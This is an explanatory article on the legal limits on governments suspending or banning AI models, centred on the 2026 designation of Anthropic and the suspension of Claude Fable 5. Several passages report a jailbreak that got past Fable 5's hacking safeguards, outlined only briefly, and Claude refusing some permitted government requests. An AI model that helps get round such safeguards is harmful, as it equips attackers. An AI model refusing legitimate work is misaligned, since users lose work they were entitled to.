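# Legal limits on government power to suspend or ban AI models and developers

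## What it means to designate, suspend or ban an AI model, and how courts test it

A government can act against an artificial intelligence (AI) model or its developer through a designation, a suspension or a ban. A designation is a formal finding that a company or model falls in a legal category, such as "supply chain risk", and the finding triggers restrictions. A suspension is an order that stops access to a model temporarily or until a condition is met. A ban withdraws a model or excludes a developer indefinitely. All three are administrative decisions that officials make under legal powers, and courts test them under administrative law. The issue became a practical one in 2026, when the American government designated the developer Anthropic a supply chain risk and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 was suspended.

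American procurement officials also use "suspend" to mean temporarily barring a company from government contracts, and "debar" to mean barring it for longer. A suspended contractor can still sell to everyone else, but suspending a model cuts off all the users the order covers, whether or not they have anything to do with the government.

Officials need legal authority to suspend or ban an AI model. In 2022 the US Supreme Court described agencies as "creatures of statute" that "possess only the authority that Congress has provided", and the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* relies on that description. The President can also draw on the Constitution, but the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) that a presidential order is unlawful if neither the Constitution nor an act of Congress authorizes it. A lawyer for a developer that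 receives a suspension order will therefore look first for the law the order cites.

A court reviewing the order decides whether it was lawful and leaves the official to judge whether it was wise. Bolinder (2026) states this limit strongly for American law, saying that judges should not interfere with an agency action that looks unwise if the agency has explained it and connected it rationally to the purpose of the statute. A judge can therefore uphold a suspension that she believes did more harm than good, or strike down a ban she favours because no statute allowed it. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not let the President impose tariffs, without considering whether tariffs are good policy. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the Court reasoned that the Constitution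 gives the taxing power to Congress, which had not delegated it in that statute.

### The government as customer and as regulator

A government may choose its suppliers when it buys AI services, but it needs a statute to forbid other people to use a model, because it is then acting as a regulator rather than a customer. On the choice of suppliers, American lawyers usually cite *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), in which the Supreme Court recognised that federal departments have broad authority to decide whom they contract with. An example of a regulatory statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), under which the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends abroad certain civilian technology with military uses.

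In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) may choose any AI vendor it likes. But the Secretary had ordered that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and the government conceded that no statute supported this. Its lawyers asked the judge to treat the order as having no legal effect, arguing that the Secretary could not have meant to do what he had no authority to do. She refused. A department that chooses its contractors freely can enforce such an order by quietly declining to hire those who disobey, so the order had consequences whether or not it had a legal basis.

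Some procurement statutes fall between buying and regulating because they let a department restrict its suppliers' suppliers as well as its own. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), an agency may bar contracts with a company and also subcontracts that use the company to perform work for the agency, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252), a defence procurement power against supply chain risk, is narrower. It covers national security systems, such as those for intelligence or the command of forces, and its regulations exclude equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally. It would not cover a defence contractor's use of a model to sort its own invoices.

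The government also faces legal limits when it acts only as a customer. Federal regulations set procedures for debarring a contractor, and the constitutional guarantees of free speech and due process (broadly, notice and a chance to answer) still apply.

### The trigger and the discretion

Under most powers of this kind, an official may act if certain facts exist. The facts or findings required before the official can use the power are the statutory trigger. The word "may" gives the official discretion over whether and how to act. Almost every dispute over an order against an AI model can be divided into questions about the trigger and questions about the discretion.

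This structure is clear in a banking case, *Calcutt v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2023), in which the Supreme Court reviewed a regulator's decision to bar the former chief executive of a Michigan bank from the industry and fine him $125,000 over loans to a group of family businesses. The statute allowed the regulator to remove and bar him if he had committed misconduct, if the bank or its depositors had suffered harm or he had gained "by reason of" it, and if it had involved dishonesty or disregard for the bank's soundness. Those conditions are the trigger for a sanction, but meeting them did not oblige the regulator to impose one. Whether to sanction him, and how severely, remained a discretionary judgment, which the Court called highly fact specific.

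An AI statute could take the same form. Suppose a law lets a regulator suspend any model that creates a serious risk of cyberattacks. If a model does not create such a risk, the regulator cannot suspend it under that law. If it does, the regulator still has to decide whether to suspend it, for how long, for all users or only some, and how much time to give a hospital to move to another system. The developer can win by showing that the risk does not exist or that the regulator made an unlawful choice about whether or how to suspend the model.

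Meeting a statute's trigger is not enough if the statute does not authorize the measure the government wants. IEEPA requires a declared national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" with its source wholly or substantially abroad, and then lets the President "regulate" or "prohibit" certain imports, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains. In the tariff case, the challengers could win without disputing any emergency, because IEEPA does not authorize tariffs even in an emergency. An official's authority therefore depends on both the trigger and the scope of the power.

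Bolinder argues that before asking whether a decision was reasonable, a court must identify the statutory grant, define its limits, and decide whether the agency stayed within them. His main complaint is about judges who skip these steps. A judge who begins with reasonableness may praise a careful explanation for something that no law permitted.

Judges also give different weight to the government's own judgment, known as deference, at the two stages. American courts once deferred to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 (Justia, *Administrative Law Cases Outline*), so judges now decide what a trigger means. They give the government more latitude in how it uses its discretion, and the most on national security. National security can even lead a court to defer on the meaning of the statute. The law firm Steptoe's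 *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit resolved ambiguities in the government's favour for that reason.

Small differences in statutory wording can affect the outcome. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may do so or "otherwise manipulate" it. The Northern District of California and the D.C. Circuit reached opposite results in 2026 partly because the judges found a requirement of bad motive in one statute but not the other.

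The trigger for a power and the discretion to use it can overlap. Both procurement statutes require a written determination that the measure is "necessary" to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". This requirement is a condition of using the power, so it belongs to the trigger, but comparing alternatives is also part of exercising discretion. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the department's silence about alternatives as both a breach of Section 3252 and a failure of reasoning.

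### Arbitrary-and-capricious review

American courts review an agency's use of discretion under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), setting aside action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". The leading case concerns a 1977 Department of Transportation rule that required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, which work without any action by the occupant. The department's safety agency estimated that these could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and it expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, mostly of a type that owners could detach and leave detached. The agency withdrew the requirement because it could no longer predict a significant rise in belt use and considered a cost of around $1 billion unreasonable for so uncertain a benefit.

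Insurance companies sued, and the Supreme Court found the agency's explanation inadequate. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, and it had given that option no consideration. In the Court's opinion, White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co*, gave four grounds on which a decision would normally be arbitrary and capricious:

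- the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- the agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- the agency's explanation runs counter to the evidence before it;
- the explanation is so implausible that neither a difference of view nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

Under the imagined law on cyberattacks, a regulator who suspended the model to help a domestic competitor would have relied on a factor outside the statute. A regulator who never asked whether the developer could simply disable the model's hacking functions would have failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. If the regulator's own tests had found no dangerous capability, an order citing those tests would run counter to the evidence. A government that called the model too dangerous for anyone to use while negotiating to buy it would have trouble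 giving a plausible explanation.

White described the scope of this review as narrow. A court may not substitute its own judgment for the agency's, and it will uphold a decision of "less than ideal clarity" if it can follow the agency's path. But Pierce (2026) calls the 1983 opinion a demanding version of the duty to give reasons. Both descriptions seem fair, because courts look closely at how carefully the agency reached its decision and much less at whether the policy is right.

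The opinion also requires an agency that rescinds a rule to give a reasoned analysis for the change, beyond what it would have to give if it had never acted. This is because the settled rule reflected the agency's informed judgment about how to carry out the statute. White was writing about regulations, but a developer whose model the government had cleared for use and then excluded would surely make the same argument.

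### The reasons given at the time

Courts also judge an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. The rule is named after the 1943 Supreme Court case *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp*. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let the managers of a company under reorganisation profit from shares they had bought during the process, basing its refusal on principles of fairness that judges had developed. The Court found that those principles did not support the order. The Commission might have justified the same result with findings under its own statute, but it had not made them, so the Court could not uphold the order on that basis.

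The Commission then reconsidered, reached the same result on grounds drawn from the statute and its own experience, and won when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1947. The Court restated the rule and added that an agency must explain its basis clearly enough that judges do not have to guess at it. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that the rule is unusual. Courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never mentioned, and an appeals court may affirm a correct decision that a lower court reached for the wrong reasons, but a court may not uphold an agency's decision on grounds the agency did not give.

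In *Calcutt*, a recent example, the appeal court found that the banking regulator had made two legal errors, including a mistake about what "by reason of" requires. It still upheld the sanctions because it thought the evidence was sufficient. The Supreme Court reversed without hearing argument, holding that the case had to go back to the regulator, which might choose differently once it applied the law correctly. The Court makes a narrow exception where "not the slightest uncertainty" remains about the outcome.

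The *Chenery* rule gives AI developers useful but limited protection. If a government suspends a model over cyberattacks and its lawyers later find a much better argument about biological weapons, they cannot use it to defend the order, but the government can issue a new order on that ground. The rule also does not test whether the stated reason was the real one. A stated reason that is not the true one is called pretext, and in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) the Supreme Court declined to accept "contrived reasons" from an agency.

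### What an official must, may and must not weigh

Courts need some way to sort the factors that Congress intended an agency to consider from those it did not. Commonwealth judges have set out such categories most explicitly. In *CREEDNZ v Governor-General* (1981), a New Zealand case about a proposed aluminium smelter, Justice Cooke distinguished the considerations that a statute requires a decision-maker to take into account from those it only permits. The UK Supreme Court built on his distinction in its 2020 review of the government's policy on a third runway at Heathrow. It identified three classes: matters the official must weigh, matters the official must not weigh, and matters left to the official's judgment.

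The considerations an official must weigh are the easiest to find, because a statute usually names them. The Act behind the seat-belt case directed the Secretary of Transportation to consider the available safety data, whether a standard was "reasonable, practicable and appropriate" for the type of vehicle, and how far it would serve the Act's purposes. Section 3252 and FASCSA likewise require officials to consider less intrusive measures. An official who honestly considers a mandatory factor can still decide that it counts for little.

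An agency may also weigh factors that the statute neither requires nor forbids. The Act did not list public opinion, but in 1976 the Secretary suspended the plan for automatic restraints because he expected widespread resistance to them, and in 1981 the agency feared that costly and ineffective belts would turn the public against later safety measures. Both arguments had some connection with safety. An agency might go further and cite the President's political priorities. In *Proposing a Place for Politics*, Watts (2009) argued that courts should accept some political reasons, while acknowledging objections such as judges' dislike of politicised agencies and the difficulty of reviewing such reasons.

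A statute or the constitution may forbid officials from acting on certain considerations, and the plainest example is a company's criticism of the government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the measures against Anthropic punished protected speech. The D.C. Circuit rejected the company's free speech claim because it found that the department had acted on a refused contract term rather than the company's views about regulation. The courts differed on the officials' motive, but neither suggested that a company's opinions could be a proper reason.

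### Britain, the Commonwealth and the European Union

British courts apply similar tests, called irrelevance, improper purpose and irrationality. A decision fails for irrelevance if the official ignored a matter that the statute required them to consider, or considered one that it excluded. It fails for improper purpose if the official used the power for a purpose other than the one for which Parliament granted it. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), the House of Lords ruled against a minister who had refused to refer dairy farmers' complaint to an investigating committee, holding that he had to use his discretion to promote the policy of the Act. Irrationality is harder to prove, because the decision must be so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. That test comes from the *Wednesbury* case of 1947, in which a cinema unsuccessfully challenged a town's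 ban on children at Sunday shows. Commonwealth courts use similar grounds and sometimes apply them more strictly. In *Roncarelli v. Duplessis* (1959), the Supreme Court of Canada held the premier of Quebec personally liable for the cancellation of a restaurant owner's liquor licence. He had brought it about because the owner kept posting bail for Jehovah's Witnesses, which had nothing to do with the purpose of the liquor licensing law.

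European Union law also requires proportionality. A measure must be suitable for achieving a legitimate aim, it must be the least onerous of the suitable options, and its burden must not be out of proportion to the aim. The Court of Justice set out the test in this form in *Fedesa* (1990), when it upheld a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming. It also held that where lawmakers have broad discretion over a complex policy, judges will strike down only a "manifestly inappropriate" measure, which makes review in those cases more lenient than the three requirements suggest. Still, the requirement to choose the least onerous measure applies across EU law as a general principle, whereas an American developer has to find such a requirement in the particular statute or argue that the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem by failing to consider an obvious alternative.

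### Statutes, regulations and guidance

Governments announce the tests for using a power in texts of different legal force. The legislature passes statutes, which bind everyone, including the government. An agency authorised by statute can make binding regulations, usually after public notice and comment. These bind the agency too until it changes them. An agency can also issue guidance, which tells the public or its own staff how it reads the law or plans to use its powers. Guidance does not have the force of law, and how far it can still bind the government is disputed.

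Section 3252 defines supply chain risk and requires a written determination. A regulation adds that certain officials must first make a joint recommendation based on a risk assessment by the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence. A 2012 internal Defense Department instruction described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". In Anthropic's case, a different under secretary made the assessment, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the department had violated its own regulation as a result. The judge cited the instruction only as background.

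A document's label does not determine its legal category. In *CropLife America v. EPA* (2003), the D.C. Circuit treated a press release as a binding regulation because the Environmental Protection Agency had used it to announce that it would not consider certain human studies of pesticides, and manufacturers could no longer rely on them.

### Collateral benefits

A collateral benefit is a good result of a decision other than the result the law granted the power to achieve. Suppose a health inspector closes a restaurant because of rats, and neighbours who have complained for years about noise now sleep well. Their sleep is a collateral benefit, and it does not make the closure unlawful, because the rats justified it. If the kitchen had been spotless and the inspector had closed the restaurant to stop the noise, the closure would be unlawful, however much the neighbours benefited.

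Cases in between are harder. An inspector who finds a minor problem in the kitchen could order either a cleaning or a month's closure, and might choose closure because of the neighbours. A regulator with power to suspend an AI model over cyberattacks could face a similar choice if the suspension would also slow a race between developers, protect jobs or give a domestic company time to catch up. Even if the danger is real and the statutory trigger is met, it is open to argument whether the regulator may consider those other benefits when deciding how severe the order should be.

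## The 2026 designation of Anthropic and suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government acted against Anthropic twice in 2026. In February and March the Department of War excluded the company from its supply chain after a contract dispute. The exclusion mainly affected military contractors. In June the Commerce Department restricted access to two new models, citing a risk that foreign military intelligence services would use them. This order led Anthropic to cut off every user of both models.

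### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. Relations were good at first. A defence security agency gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Department of War signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The usage policy for the department was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could identify a target and fire on it without a human decision.

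In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause letting the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. He also offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the clause in every contract for AI services.

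Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to serve national defence needs, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. On February 26, Amodei publicly refused, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

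President Trump responded on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, a little over an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Department of War and other agencies already relying on it six months to phase it out. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out. Hegseth posted on X about an hour later, accusing Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". He directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it, calling the decision final.

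Other agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, announced it was suspending Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

### The determinations of March 3

On Monday, March 2, after the announcement, Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Amodei, completed a formal four-page memorandum explaining why Anthropic was a risk. He warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the department would be operating a "black box" under the control of a hostile party. He attributed the danger largely to Anthropic's conduct during the negotiations. He wrote that the company had insisted on terms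 stricter than the law, claimed an approval role in operational decisions, become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and questioned the use of Claude during active military operations.

Anthropic disputed much of this. Its head of public sector business said in a court declaration that a deployed model does not change by itself and that the company cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once it is on the department's systems. Michael later said that the "approval role" referred to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them for permission to make an exception to a restriction. The questioning about military operations was a comment one Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

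The government also relied on Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The two courts that heard the dispute differed on what Anthropic could control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the limits in the military usage policy as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. The D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic also trains restrictions into Claude, and that such restrictions had stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

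On March 3 Hegseth signed determinations under both Section 3252 and FASCSA. For FASCSA, he found that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", that removing it was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). He also found an urgent national security interest in acting immediately. On March 4 he sent Anthropic separate notices under the two laws, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports from the company's court filing. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and told him, "I think we are very close here."

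On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. This was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, as the D.C. Circuit noted in an April order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Amodei said publicly that the designation would leave the "vast majority" of Anthropic's customers unaffected. But more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and it estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if all the measures took effect. The estimate assumed that Anthropic could do no business with federal agencies or defence contractors, which explains much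 of the difference between it and Amodei's statement.

### The two definitions of supply chain risk

Congress passed the provision that became Section 3252 after a Senate committee warned in 2010 that the globalised technology industry left military systems open to attack. FASCSA gives a similar power to agency heads generally. The two laws' definitions of "supply chain risk" share much of their wording.

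| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Target | A national security system, from its design and manufacture to its operation and maintenance | Covered information technology products, from design through to disposal and retirement |
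| Effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the function, use or operation of the products, or of information on them |
| Written findings | The measure is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same findings, with a statement of which procurement actions the agency may take |
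| Notice to the company | No requirement in the statute to give advance notice | Advance notice and a chance to respond, or, if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, notice as soon as practicable afterwards |

Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to notify congressional committees and explain which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that did not discuss any alternatives.

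### The launch and suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government kept working with Anthropic after the designation. In April the company began offering an early version of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations for cyber defence under Project Glasswing. Amodei discussed collaborating on it with senior White House officials on April 17, and according to news reports around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. On June 2 the administration issued an executive order setting up a voluntary process for developers and the government to cooperate on releasing advanced models.

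Anthropic released its next models on June 9. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block potentially harmful requests, including requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a few Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. The letter required a licence before Anthropic could give either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order could cover those employees because American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as a "deemed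 export". Lutnick cited ECRA and a regulation on foreign military intelligence, a use of export law that Mayer Brown calls novel. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to News Times (2026).

Lutnick did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Willison (2026), who was running a script that sent Fable 5 a message every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Even businesses with all-American staff had to replace Fable 5 wherever they had built it into their software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) discusses this problem and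 describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced available.

### The disagreement over the safeguard bypass

Press accounts differ on how fully Lutnick explained the restrictions. News Times reported that he gave no basis for them beyond the laws he cited. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Both accounts could be accurate if Lutnick named the danger without offering evidence for it. Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specific details.

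The immediate cause seems to have been a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to get around, or "jailbreak", Fable 5's safeguards. Mayer Brown, relying on public reporting, says that a US company warned senior officials of a method that gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding previously unknown vulnerabilities and writing working code to exploit them. Anthropic described something much less serious in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It said the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of it.

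Anthropic acknowledged that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow weakness of this kind, new releases across the industry would essentially stop. It also supported giving the government power to block unsafe models if a statute established a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, gave a fuller account and acknowledged that Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit one vulnerability. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit. These results support the claim that the reported outputs gave attackers nothing new, although Anthropic had an interest in reaching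 that conclusion. They are weaker evidence about what a determined attacker might have achieved by developing the technique further. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

### Objections from customers and Congress

The order worried other developers and their customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its statutory authority.

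On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and whether other publicly available models had the same capability. They wanted to know whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, what criteria the department would use to restore access, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed ECRA's interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies. They requested answers by June 26.

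There had been no interagency review, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

### The terms for lifting the order

Lutnick partly relaxed the order on June 26, the day by which the House members had asked for answers. He removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff, but left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, though only to organisations the government had approved. Lutnick wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

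On June 30, 18 days after the original letter, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the two models no longer required a licence, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day and continued discussing wider access to Mythos 5 with the government.

The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks particular requests. Anthropic trained it while working with the government and said it stopped the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and some users complained after the relaunch that Fable 5 had become worse. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the added safeguards as part of an agreement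 with the government.

Anthropic also announced four commitments:

- to give government evaluators early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
- to notify the government quickly of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
- to work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

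It is unclear how many of these were conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic presented them as a mix of existing cooperation and new proposals, and the commitment Lutnick mentioned on June 26 was much less specific. His public explanation also went beyond the jailbreak. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, ensure alignment across the government and strengthen American leadership in AI.

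Mayer Brown reported that on June 26 a second developer said it was giving its new models first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. *Fable's Return and Fallout* identifies OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models as the subject of an early government review and calls that review mandatory. The developer, however, described a request in its statement and called the limited release a "short-term step".

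### The litigation over the designation

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Congress sends FASCSA cases directly to the D.C. Circuit, while the Section 3252 and constitutional claims could go to a federal trial court. The California injunction of March 26 blocked the February directives and the Section 3252 designation but did not require the department to use Claude. The trial court has since made it permanent. The FASCSA designation remains in force, so contractors must still keep Claude out of their work for the department, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) explains.

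Michael celebrated the D.C. Circuit's ruling on X, writing that "the hammer of justice has smashed" Anthropic's arguments (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the petition (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government replied that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case when the government filed its response.

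| Date in 2026 | Court | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Both courts | Anthropic files its two challenges |
| March 26 | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | Judge Lin issues a preliminary injunction against the President's directive, Hegseth's directive and the Section 3252 designation |
| April 2 | Ninth Circuit | The government appeals against the injunction; the court later pauses the appeal at both sides' request |
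| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | The judges refuse to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case continues, but agree to hear it quickly |
| May 19 | D.C. Circuit | The judges hear oral argument |
| August 27 | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | Judge Lin grants Anthropic summary judgment (a decision without trial) on most claims, finding unlawful retaliation and a breach of Section 3252 |
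| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | The judges uphold the FASCSA designation by two votes to one, ruling that the statute does not require a hostile motive |
| October 13 | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asks the panel or the full court to rehear the case |
| November 18 | D.C. Circuit | The government opposes rehearing |

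## The argument that security decisions belong to the executive

Defenders of the designation argue that executive officials, rather than judges or suppliers, should decide which national security risks the government takes. They think a court should uphold the decision if a statute covers the case and the official had a rational ground for acting. The Justice Department made this argument for Hegseth, and Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao accepted most of it when they upheld the FASCSA designation in September 2026. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former officials of the first Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government.

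Supporters of this argument do not claim that courts have no role. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed with Judge Lin that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review", but objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

### The reasons for leaving the decision to officials

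AFPI argues mainly from accountability, because voters can remove a President whose military uses AI badly but do not elect the chief executive of an AI company. O'Neill (2026) wrote in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that in national defence "operational control can't rest with a private permission structure". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly said after the government's first win in the D.C. Circuit in April that "our military needs full access to Anthropic's models" if the technology is part of its sensitive systems, according to the radio station WFMD.

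This reasoning is stronger against a company than against a court, because a judge who enforces FASCSA is enforcing conditions that elected members of Congress imposed on the Secretary. It is also debatable how much control Anthropic had claimed, since it had refused to supply Claude for two uses and had offered to help the department move to another supplier. Thayer answers that a company may decline the government's business but cannot reasonably expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

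The Justice Department relied more on the difficulty of proving a risk in advance. An official who excludes a supplier can rarely show afterwards that harm would have followed, and waiting for proof may mean waiting until an operation fails. The government argued in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that "judicial deference to the Secretary's considered judgment is at its apex" on such predictions, as quoted in Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' from 'demonstrably false premise'* (2026). At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao asked Anthropic's lawyer whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But a company can hardly disprove such a prediction either, so a court that defers completely would have to accept any prediction an official made.

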